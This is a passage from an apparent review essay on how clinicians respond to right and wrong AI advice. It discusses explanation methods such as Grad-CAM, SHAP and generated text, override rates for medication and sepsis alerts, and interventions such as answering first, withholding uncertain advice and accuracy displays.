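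A weight of that size can be reasonable. Rosbach and colleagues note that giving a well-meaning, independent adviser about half the weight is generally sensible, and that people usually give only about 30%. The experts performed better overall with the AI, but averaging does harm when the pathologist gives a poor estimate as much weight as a good one.

In about 7% of the aided readings, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction. That percentage is of all aided readings, including those in which the AI was right. The same calculation for the dermatologists gives 1.5%, rather than the 14% above. Some of the gap is probably because the pathologists faced wrong advice more often. Another part of the gap may have nothing to do with the AI. Experts disagree a lot about tumour percentages, so a pathologist who re-read a borderline image two weeks later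 might well put it on the other side of the 25% line without any advice. The experiment had no second unaided reading to show how often this happens.

Half of the readings had a time limit. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate, and the experts relied more on the AI's figure.

### Why the results point both ways

Whether clinicians answered before seeing the advice seems to explain much of the difference between studies. The dermatologists and the participants in the six pooled simulations had to give an answer first, and they rarely changed it. The nurses saw the advice together with the case, as did the physicians who read X-rays for Gaube and colleagues, and wrong advice did more visible damage. The pathologists fit this pattern too. They had answered two weeks before seeing the advice, so they had no fresh answer to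 defend, and they gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own.

Separate experiments differ in many ways, so comparing them can't easily show whether clinicians do better when they see the AI's recommendation before or after making their own assessment. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each, and only one tested the order directly. Clinicians in that study performed better when they saw the recommendation first. Making their own assessment first may protect clinicians against wrong advice, but it also makes them more likely to reject right advice, which can do more harm overall if the tool is usually right.

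Expertise also matters, but not consistently. In the studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed, five comparisons found experts less inclined than non-experts to follow the AI, and another five found no clear difference. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. Nine studies found similar performance gains for both groups, six found larger gains for non-experts, and two found larger gains for experts.

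Jackson and colleagues suggest that experts' reluctance is broadly appropriate, since people who already do well have less to gain from help. This makes sense when experts are better at the task, but in the dermatology experiment they were barely better. Dermatologists with more than five years of experience got 64.1% of the images right unaided, compared with 63.5% for the others, and the AI got 79%. The more experienced dermatologists still relied on the AI slightly less, so seniority seems to have made them a little more reluctant without making them noticeably more accurate.

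Whether clinicians judged images or text is a weaker explanation. The dermatologists judged images and mostly kept their own answers, while the nurses judged text and often accepted what they read. But the mammogram readers also judged images, and wrong suggestions affected them severely. Clinicians don't always defer to text either. In a 2024 randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently gained little of its advantage, although they may have asked it the wrong questions rather than rejected its answers.

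Whether the clinician can check the advice against something probably matters more than the format. A dermatologist can look at the lesion again, but a nurse who reads four sentences about a fictional patient can't examine him or order a test. She has to judge the recommendation mostly by how plausible it sounds, and the study wasn't designed to test whether she could make the diagnosis herself. Jackson and colleagues caution that 29 of their 45 studies used images or video, where much of the work is visual search, so the results may not carry over to tasks that depend on reasoning from a history.

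A tool that errs more often gives clinicians more chances to follow wrong advice, so the rate at which they follow it will rise if calculated over all decisions. More frequent errors may also make clinicians more suspicious, which would lower the share of wrong advice they accept. The nurses faced the highest stated error rate, 52%, and how often they accepted the advice doesn't suggest much suspicion. But their series began with four right recommendations, and the mammogram readers' with ten, and these early successes may have set their expectations. The dermatologists and most of the participants in the pooled simulations faced error rates of about 20%. Hospitals would hope for tools that are wrong much less often. Clinicians might then be less watchful and accept a larger share of the rare errors, but these experiments can't settle whether they would.

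Twelve of the 45 studies used simulated AI. When researchers assign errors at random, some fall on easy cases, where any competent clinician will notice them. A real model tends to err on images that are blurred, unusual or unlike its training data, and those may be difficult for people as well. Simulation could therefore make clinicians look better at catching errors than they would be in practice. Rosbach and colleagues used a working model for roughly this reason. Simulated errors can also fall on harder cases by chance. Küper and colleagues chose the five cases that would get wrong advice without regard to difficulty, but the dermatologists' first answers were right 51% of the time on those images and 67% of the time on the others.

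### Findings that hold across the studies

Wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in 9 of the 10 studies that Jackson and colleagues count in their review's summary. In 10 of 11 studies in the review, clinicians' existing attitudes, such as trust in AI or confidence in their own ability, predicted how readily they accepted AI advice.

The effect of wrong advice is better supported than the effect of clinicians' attitudes, because researchers can plant errors and compare the results. Clinicians' attitudes predate the study and may be correlated with age, specialty or past experience of poor software. The studies also measured attitudes in very different ways. In the more recent nurse study, participants who intended to use AI gave its recommendations higher trust ratings, but those who reported trusting AI at the start did not clearly do so.

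In the studies that checked, clinicians agreed with wrong advice less often than with right advice, and wrong advice made them less confident in their decisions. But they don't tell the two apart well enough to avoid being misled. Clinicians who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to switch to the AI's, so a persuasive wrong answer has the most influence on the cases they find hardest.

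Only five of the 45 studies measured attitudes, actions and performance together. When performance did not improve in the others, readers often cannot tell whether clinicians distrusted the advice, trusted it and were misled, or already knew the answer. Only one study followed clinicians' decisions over time, and it did so for two weeks.

### Override rates in hospitals and clinics

Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that many second-opinion tools fall short outside the laboratory, and Jackson and colleagues cite two deployed systems that seem to support this. One guided efforts to prevent blood clots in hospitalised children, and the other supported triage in emergency departments. Clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, and patients' outcomes didn't change.

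Medication alerts provide far more data. When a doctor enters a prescription, software checks it against rules about factors such as allergies, drug interactions and kidney function, and displays a warning if it finds a conflict. These rules are usually simple enough to read, so the alerts are not opaque in the way a neural network is. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined about 157,000 alerts and found that prescribers had overridden 53% of them.

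Nanji and colleagues also checked whether the overrides were justified. Prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney-function alerts at similar rates (77% and 78%), but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones. A hospital that looked only at override rates would miss this difference. Many recorded allergies are old or mild, or concern a drug the patient has since taken safely, so a doctor often has good reason to dismiss the warning. Failing kidneys clear many drugs more slowly, so a doctor who keeps the usual dose may harm the patient.

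The timing of the alerts also raises the rate. An alert appears only after the prescriber has chosen a drug, and only if the software flags that choice, so the count excludes every case in which the prescriber and the software agree. The closest experimental comparison is therefore the 72% of disagreements in which clinicians kept their own answer in the six simulations, not the share of all advice that clinicians reject.

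An overridden alert may still have influenced the doctor. She might prescribe the drug but order a blood test for the following week, and the software would record only an override. *Over-Relying on Reliance* argues more broadly that measures of trust, reliance and acceptance miss other ways a tool can help clinicians.

Mistaken overrides are harder to identify with sepsis alerts. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals use machine-learned models to warn of it early. In *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied one such model at five American hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts, confirmed 38% of those, and declined to confirm the rest. The 11% they never evaluated count as ignored rather than overridden.

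Clinicians can be right not to confirm most alerts. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested another widely used sepsis model, made by the records company Epic, on patients at a Michigan hospital system. Its area under the curve was 0.63, so a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, compared with 50% for guessing. At the alert threshold they tested, only 12% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. A doctor who dismissed every alert would have been right about 88% of the flagged patients but would have lost any help the model could give with the other 12%.

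Even a careful review may not establish which alerts doctors were wrong to dismiss. No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, and researchers who work from hospital records often infer it partly from whether doctors ordered antibiotics and blood cultures. If a doctor dismisses a correct alert and orders neither, the patient may not meet the researchers' definition of sepsis, and they will then count the dismissal as correct.

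## Do explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong?

Clinicians follow a good deal of wrong advice, and there is little evidence that explaining the advice helps them catch the errors. In most experiments so far, explanations either made people follow advice more or made little difference. A doctor who sees bad reasons for a recommendation should be more willing to override it. An explanation helps if it raises the share of wrong recommendations she overrides ($d$ in the earlier formula) without raising the share of right ones she overrides ($f$) enough to cancel the gain. An explanation that only makes advice more convincing lowers both shares.

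### How post-hoc explanations are made

A model simple enough to read needs no post-hoc explanation. For other models, what a clinician can learn depends on the kind of explanation the developers choose.

Heat maps mark the parts of an image that raised the model's score for a diagnosis. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explained skin-cancer tools, and the image-based method they used most often was Grad-CAM, the review reports. An image-recognition network passes a picture through layers of filters, and a late layer produces a set of coarse grids $A^1, A^2, \dots$, each recording where one visual pattern appears. Grad-CAM works out how much the score $y$ would change if each cell of a grid changed slightly. It averages those changes over the grid's $n$ cells to get a weight, then adds up the weighted grids and drops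 any negative totals:

$$w_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_i}, \qquad \text{heat}_i=\max\Big(0,\sum_k w_k A^k_i\Big).$$

The software stretches the result over the picture in colour. If the colour falls on a ruler lying beside a mole, something is clearly wrong with the model. If it falls on the mole, the doctor learns much less, because she can't tell whether the network responded to a ragged edge, a dark colour or a hair. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, adds that Grad-CAM may highlight broad regions rather than precise structures.

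For models that use a patient's record, the usual explanation is a list of contributing factors. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP, another common method, divides the prediction among the factors. Suppose a model's estimate is 10% for an average patient, 15% with this patient's age alone, 20% with her troponin alone, and 30% with both. Age adds 5 points if it enters first and 10 if it enters second, so its SHAP value is the average, 7.5. Troponin adds 10 or 15, which averages to 12.5, and together the two values account for the full 20-point rise.

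An explanation that listed "no earlier heart attack" as lowering the risk would have alerted the doctor whose patient had an unrecorded heart attack. But an explanation that listed only the top three factors, like those in the Australian intensive care study, might have left that factor out.

Such explanations are also approximations. Hildt describes a project in which Shad and colleagues trained three neural networks to grade dementia from brain scans. All three were more than 82% accurate, but LIME marked partly different brain regions for each. A neurologist looking at the marked scan couldn't tell whether the networks had used different regions or LIME had misidentified the regions some of them used.

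Another method is to show similar cases. The network reduces each image to a long list of numbers, and the software finds the training images with the closest lists. If the network predicts melanoma but two of the three closest images show harmless moles, the doctor has a reason to doubt the prediction. She won't get that warning if the software displays only images that share the predicted diagnosis.

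A confidence score is the probability that the model assigns to its answer. Doctors can use it to decide when to check an answer, even though it gives no reasons, as long as the scores match how often the model is right. For example, about 80% of the answers scored at 80% should be right. Scores that are accurate for one group of patients may not be for another.

Finally, a language model can write out the reasons for a diagnosis in ordinary prose, whether it made the diagnosis itself or another model did.

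### A good argument for the wrong diagnosis

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used their own classifier to diagnose each skin image. They then gave the image and the diagnosis to GPT-4V, a language model that accepts pictures, and asked it to explain the reason for the diagnosis.

In one case the classifier mistook a dysplastic naevus, an unusual-looking but non-cancerous mole, for a melanoma. GPT-4V's text supported melanoma, partly because "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a standard warning sign, but dysplastic naevi are often asymmetrical too, so the observation may well have been true. Xu and colleagues found that the texts rarely contained invented signs. More often they cited features that were only partly present or hard to see, so a reader who checked the text against the picture could easily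 have been reassured about the diagnosis.

The text also couldn't describe what the classifier had computed, because GPT-4V received only the picture and a label. If the classifier had output "melanoma" because of a shadow in the corner of the photograph, GPT-4V would have had no information about that. Given the same picture labelled "naevus", it would presumably have generated reasons for that label too.

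### Heat maps and deliberately biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether explanations would keep a bad model from misleading clinicians. In the experiment, 457 American hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, viewed their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For some patients they saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and for others predictions that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps as explanations of the predictions.

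Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the predictions added or took away.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps may have reduced the harm from the biased model by about two points, but the 95% interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Even a 7.2-point improvement would have offset only part of the harm. Replacing the biased model with the accurate one improved results by about 14 points.

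### Lay people and primary care physicians

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xu and colleagues compared more types of explanation. They asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians to name up to three possible diagnoses for a wider range of skin conditions. Each participant judged 12 images and saw the AI's predictions in one of four forms: with a confidence score only, with a heat map, with similar images, or with text from GPT-4V. The similar images always had the same label as the prediction.

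Text explanations increased the AI's influence on lay people whether its predictions were right or wrong. Right predictions raised their accuracy by 13.4 points with a text explanation and 8.6 with only a confidence score, while wrong predictions lowered it by 21.1 and 14.6 points. The gap between the effects of right and wrong predictions was 11.3 points wider with text explanations (95% interval 1.0 to 21.6).

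Text still gave the lay participants the largest overall improvement, because 10 of every 12 predictions they saw were right. On these figures, text would help more than a confidence score alone as long as the model was wrong less than about 42% of the time. But text helped by persuading people, even when the explanation was poor. When the AI was right but dermatologists had rated the explanation as low quality, text raised accuracy about 9 points more than similar images did, and 11 or 12 points more than heat maps did.

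Press accounts differ on how the physicians performed. MIT's own report, Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, says they did best with the prediction alone. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) opens by suggesting that explanations might do more harm than good in some situations, but later says that the physicians' results with and without text did not differ significantly. The preprint estimates how many percentage points each form of advice added to the accuracy of the physicians' first-choice diagnosis.

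| Shown with the prediction | Gain over no AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 25.8 | 16.8 to 34.9 |
| Heat map | 21.6 | 12.7 to 30.5 |
| Similar images | 21.0 | 11.2 to 30.7 |
| Generated text | 17.7 | 9.0 to 26.4 |

Physicians who saw text did far better than they had without AI. Their gain was 8.1 points smaller than with only a confidence score, but the interval for that difference runs from 20.7 points smaller to 4.4 points larger. The study averaged fewer than 40 physicians per type of explanation, too few to tell whether text did serious harm or gave a small benefit. Zewe's ranking is right, but it could easily be due to chance.

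If text explanations hurt the physicians' performance, they probably did so when the AI was right. The physicians' gain from right predictions was 10.0 points smaller with text than with a confidence score (interval 22.1 smaller to 2.1 larger). When the AI was wrong, they did 2.8 points better with text, but the interval runs from 9.3 points worse to 14.9 better. Lay people showed the opposite pattern, so physicians may have read the text more critically. They may also just have found it unhelpful.

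Wrong AI predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy in Xu and colleagues' study, but that accuracy had little room to fall, since without AI their first diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of images. A physician who first takes a Lyme disease rash for psoriasis, then changes her answer to the AI's equally wrong "atopic dermatitis", has followed wrong advice without lowering her score. Xu and colleagues call the physicians resilient, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, describes expertise as a firewall. To show resilience, the researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

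The study also compared the physicians with 320 medical students doing the same task. Students were about 7 percentage points more likely to be right only when the AI was right. This is weak evidence of deference, because someone who can't diagnose a rash alone will get it wrong when the AI is wrong, whether or not she listens to it. On the same measure, physicians looked more deferential when they saw the AI's text before giving their own answer.

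One result does favour text explanations. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with text, compared with 0.08 without AI. When the AI was wrong, confidence also matched accuracy better with text than with the other explanations. Confidence that matches accuracy can help physicians judge when to ask a dermatologist. However, this was one of many comparisons in the study, and it needs repeating.

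Explanations may be more useful to specialists, particularly when they use the specialists' own criteria. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda and colleagues, 2024) found that such explanations increased dermatologists' trust and confidence, but Xu and colleagues note that the explanations did not clearly improve accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), a later study of 76 dermatologists, found an average accuracy of 79.9% with AI advice alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. Thirty-four did better with explanations and 20 did worse. The average gain is unlikely to be chance, but we can't tell from it whether the dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors or accepted more of its right answers.

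### Radiologists and three kinds of advice

A radiology experiment did separate those possibilities. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and short histories. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

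| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GPT-4's first choice | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| How often they followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| How often they followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

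The ranges in the last two rows depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct.

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning did best, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them identify and correct the model's errors. That may be true compared with seeing a list of five possible diagnoses. But the table shows that radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a single diagnosis. They did better than that group because they accepted more of the right diagnoses, and they were also given more right diagnoses to accept.

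The second advantage accounts for part of the 7.2-point gap between those two groups. GPT-4 was right on one more case in 20 when it reasoned step by step, which alone would account for roughly 1 to 4.5 points, depending on how often radiologists who rejected a wrong diagnosis found the right one. The reasoning group stayed ahead when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was correct. When they kept only the cases on which all three forms were equally right or wrong, its lead was no longer statistically significant. They point out that this excludes the cases on which AI support made the most difference.

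The list of five had a worse effect on errors. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop considering others. This is plausible, but GPT-4 erred on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each form, and not always on the same ones. A few difficult cases could explain some of the difference.

Faulty reasoning didn't seem to make the radiologists less likely to accept a correct diagnosis. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis by incorrect reasoning, they followed it 94% of the time, compared with 91% when the reasoning was correct. Accepting these diagnoses did no harm, but the similar rates suggest that the radiologists were judging whether the diagnosis fitted the scan rather than checking the argument for it.

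### Better explanations or better testing?

Researchers disagree about whether clinicians need explanations. Supporters argue that clinicians need reasons to make an informed decision. Hildt writes that without them, clinicians can only choose whether to rely on the system. Hildt also cites Amann and colleagues, who suggested that explanations could have made the Copenhagen dispatchers trust the cardiac-arrest alerts and act on them. Getting people to comply is a different aim from informing their decisions, and it helps only when the alerts are right.

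In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue instead that post-hoc explanations can't reliably show whether an individual recommendation is right, and that thorough testing of the model's performance protects patients better. (Ghassemi is also an investigator on the dermatology study.) Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work. The comparison is imperfect because a drug is the same in every hospital, whereas a model's accuracy can fall when the patients or the records change. But that is a reason to retest the model in each new place rather than rely on explanations.

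If explanations help clinicians check a model's advice, clinicians who see them should override more wrong advice, and biased models should do less harm. Neither effect is clear in these experiments. Heat maps did little to reduce the harm from the biased model, radiologists caught no more errors with reasoning than with a diagnosis alone, and lay people caught fewer with text explanations. The physicians' results are too imprecise to show whether explanations helped.

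If testing matters more, clinicians' accuracy should depend mainly on the model's accuracy, as it did in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. Xu and colleagues point to similar evidence from Groh and colleagues, who gave primary care physicians one of two skin-diagnosis tools. The gap between the physicians' accuracy on light and dark skin narrowed with the tool that was 84% accurate and widened with the one that was 47% accurate.

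Explanations that merely persuade can still reduce errors if the model is accurate enough. In the earlier example, a clinician overrode 60 of 100 wrong recommendations and 90 of 900 right ones, and made 130 errors. Suppose an explanation persuades her to override only 50 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones. She accepts ten more wrong recommendations but rejects 45 fewer right ones, so her errors fall to 95. If the model were wrong 400 times in 1,000, the same change in her override rates would raise her errors from 220 to 230. A hospital therefore has to test how often the model is wrong before it can tell whether a persuasive explanation is safe.

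Test results are averages, so they can't show a doctor that her patient is an exception. An explanation that lists the model's inputs sometimes can, by showing her that the model lacked information she has. The skin and radiology experiments couldn't test this use of explanations, because the participants had no information beyond the images the model was given.

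## What helps clinicians override the right recommendations?

Besides adding explanations, researchers have tried to help clinicians reject wrong advice by changing when the advice appears, whether it appears at all, how much clinicians know about such tools, and what the screen shows about the model's accuracy.

A useful measure has to help clinicians tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Making them more suspicious of all recommendations isn't enough, and can increase errors. In the earlier example, the clinician overrode 60 of 100 wrong recommendations and 90 of 900 right ones, so she made 130 errors by accepting 40 wrong recommendations and overriding 90 right ones. If a warning raised her overrides to 80 and 180, she would make 200 errors.

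### Answering before seeing the advice

If a doctor writes down her diagnosis before the software shows its own, the software can't influence what she writes, and she will notice if the two differ. This is a simple form of cognitive forcing, a required step that makes the clinician think before accepting advice. Medicine and aviation used such steps before AI researchers borrowed them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites checklists, diagnostic "time-outs" and having to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

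*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared seeing an AI's analysis before answering a case with seeing it afterwards. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to show where its analysis agreed with and differed from the physician's, and to comment on each diagnosis. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as PubMed, then saw the analysis and kept or revised their answers.

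| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answered first, before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Answered first, after seeing the AI | 82% |
| Saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians who saw the AI first scored three points higher than those who answered first, but this gap could be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score closest to a real decision, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

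Answering first may have held the others back because people tend to defend an answer they have already given, as the dermatologists seemed to. It may also have made the AI's advice worse. These physicians pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the model sometimes used them despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. A doctor who got such a reply might take it as an independent second opinion confirming her answer, when the model had partly copied it. Developers could prevent this by running the model before it receives her answer and hiding the result until she has committed to one.

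Seeing the AI's output also made some answers worse. Among physicians who answered before seeing it, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The trial is better evidence about how physicians use a good model than about whether they can resist a bad one. Everett and colleagues did not deliberately add errors to the AI's answers, and the AI outscored the unaided physicians by 12 points, so moving towards its answer usually helped.

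Xu and colleagues also compared having clinicians answer before and after seeing the AI's output, using a skin-diagnosis AI that made some mistakes. They recommend that clinicians answer first. The share of physicians classed as fully deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's text explanation came first, but that difference amounts to three or four people, because the experiment divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, about 19 in each. Physicians' final accuracy was about the same in either order.

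Deferential physicians were also less accurate before they saw any advice, and Xu and colleagues infer that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. This is plausible, but the study counted physicians as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right, so this definition partly guarantees the result.

### Stricter forcing steps

Software can require users to think beyond their first answer. *An Experimental Comparison* describes research in which people who had to consider why the AI might be wrong over-relied on it less than people who saw ordinary explanations. However, users often found the steps that best reduced over-reliance frustrating or cumbersome.

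*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that forcing steps reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions, but cites an exception from psychiatry. In a study with 373 participants, three such steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking (those with a low "need for cognition"), who presumably most need a prompt to think. A clinician who must type a reason for agreeing can enter anything the form accepts.

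### Withholding uncertain advice

Software can also hide advice that is likely to be wrong and leave the clinician to decide alone, which researchers call selective prediction. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested it with 259 hospital clinicians. As in the group's earlier heat-map experiment, the patients had acute respiratory failure. The clinicians chose whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

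Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw every prediction. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions that the researchers had marked for withholding, nearly all of which were wrong. The table covers only decisions to which the marked predictions applied.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
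| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment but did not reduce the extra missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a treatment may be the more harmful mistake for these patients.

When the model showed nothing for pneumonia, clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although they had ticked a box confirming that the model "may or may not" have detected signs of it. Or the conditions still on the screen may have come to mind more easily. A doctor who sees a high score for heart failure and nothing for pneumonia has a ready explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may not look for another.

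The size of the benefit is uncertain. Jabbour and colleagues compared both AI groups with the unaided decisions rather than with each other, so the five-point recovery in accuracy could be due to chance. Every clinician also did the unaided cases first, so fatigue might have lowered accuracy on later cases.

Experience with decision support may reduce the side effect. Among clinicians who had used it before, the rate of missed treatment was 2 percentage points higher with withholding than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among those who hadn't. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference statistically.

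This experiment withheld advice more accurately than any clinic could, because the researchers knew each patient's true diagnosis. They hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions they hid were right. A real system has to use a signal such as the model's confidence, so it will also hide good advice.

Suppose the model that is wrong 100 times in 1,000 withholds 150 recommendations, 60 of them wrong and 90 right. If the clinician had seen them and overridden at her usual rates, she would have made 33 errors, 24 by following wrong advice and 9 by rejecting right advice. To make fewer errors alone, she has to get more than 78% of these cases right. At the 62% accuracy of the unaided clinicians in the experiment, she would make 57 errors. Withholding helps only if she does well alone on cases the model often gets wrong, and those are often difficult for people too.

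### Training in AI use

Training should help if it teaches clinicians to expect errors and look for them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* suggests that a general course is not enough. Ihsan Qazi's group ran the trial in Pakistan in mid-2025 with 44 physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians then diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice on each. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases.

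Physicians with the unaltered advice scored 84.9%, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). That is an average over six cases, only three of which had flawed advice. If the flawed advice did no harm on the other three, it lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where it appeared. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that consulting the advice was optional and that about 70% of participants in each group did.

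The training may still have helped, since every participant had taken the course and untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial also compared the second group with physicians who received good advice rather than no advice, so part of the 14-point difference comes from help the second group never received.

Teaching doctors where a particular tool fails might be more useful than a general course on how language models fail, which can't show them which of six answers is wrong. Xu and colleagues found that their skin AI tended to outperform people when the signs of disease were subtle, but performed poorly on atypical symptoms or unexpected features in the image. A doctor who knew this could reserve her checking for cases that look unusual. The pattern comes from a handful of example images, so someone would have to confirm it before teaching it.

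### Showing how often the model is right

When a doctor and a model disagree, the doctor should side with whichever is more accurate for that kind of patient. The model's record on similar patients in her own clinic would therefore be the most useful thing to show her. No trial seems to have tested this.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating was averaged across three language models from different families.

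The group with the extra information scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the flawed advice lowered scores as much as it did in the earlier trial, the display made up about half of the loss.

The traffic light probably accounted for most of the effect, though the trial can't confirm this because the same physicians saw both the traffic light and the benchmark figure. A benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it can make a doctor more or less cautious overall but can't show her which answers are wrong.

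The light might work less well on errors that ChatGPT makes by itself. Researchers inserted the errors used to test the light, and another model may easily spot a mistake that ChatGPT would not have made. Models trained on similar text could make the same mistakes as each other, and the light would then be green for a wrong answer.

Errors were also far more common in the trial than a clinic would accept. Suppose the light turns red for 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If half of the answers are wrong, as in the trial, where three of the six cases were altered, about 88% of red lights mark an error. If only 10% are wrong, about 44% of red lights mark an error. A doctor could still find 70 of the 100 errors in every 1,000 answers by checking the 160 that were lit red. But she would find nothing wrong more than half the time, and might stop checking.

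A local record of how often the model was right about similar patients doesn't require other models, but it takes many patients to build. If the model was right about 18 of the last 20 similar patients, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. A doctor who is right 80% of the time still wouldn't know whether to trust the model's judgment or their own. With 180 right out of 200, the range narrows to 85% to 94%. A stricter definition of "similar" makes the record more relevant but leaves fewer patients to count.

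### Agentic models, and what a ranking measures

Giving clinicians something specific to check may also help. An agentic language model uses outside tools, such as a literature search or a clinical calculator, and can display their results. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a young woman with a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. With them, it found a guideline warning against adenosine in patients like her and switched to verapamil. A doctor can check a cited guideline more easily than an unsupported argument.

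In a study by Yan and colleagues, three physicians split 315 cases from examinations, textbooks and similar sources between them. For each case, they saw answers from OpenAI's o3 with tools, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o. They judged the reasoning of o3 with tools more trustworthy in 84% of cases. They also ranked the three answers by how willing they would be to adopt them, and the researchers counted a wrong answer ranked first as over-reliance. The physicians ranked 23.9% of the wrong answers from o3 with tools first, compared with 27.4% of those from o3 without tools.

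Ranking an answer first is different from deciding to treat a patient. Physicians had to rank one answer first in every case, so a physician who thought all three were wrong still had to "rely" on one. If a physician ranked a right answer second to another right answer, that counted as distrust of the AI. Even random ranking would put a third of each model's wrong answers first.

The answers could also name up to five possibilities and counted as correct if the right one was among them. A doctor treating the woman has to choose one drug, can order a test or call a cardiologist, and will see what happens to her. So the 23.9% is not comparable with the 50% of wrong recommendations that the nurses accepted.

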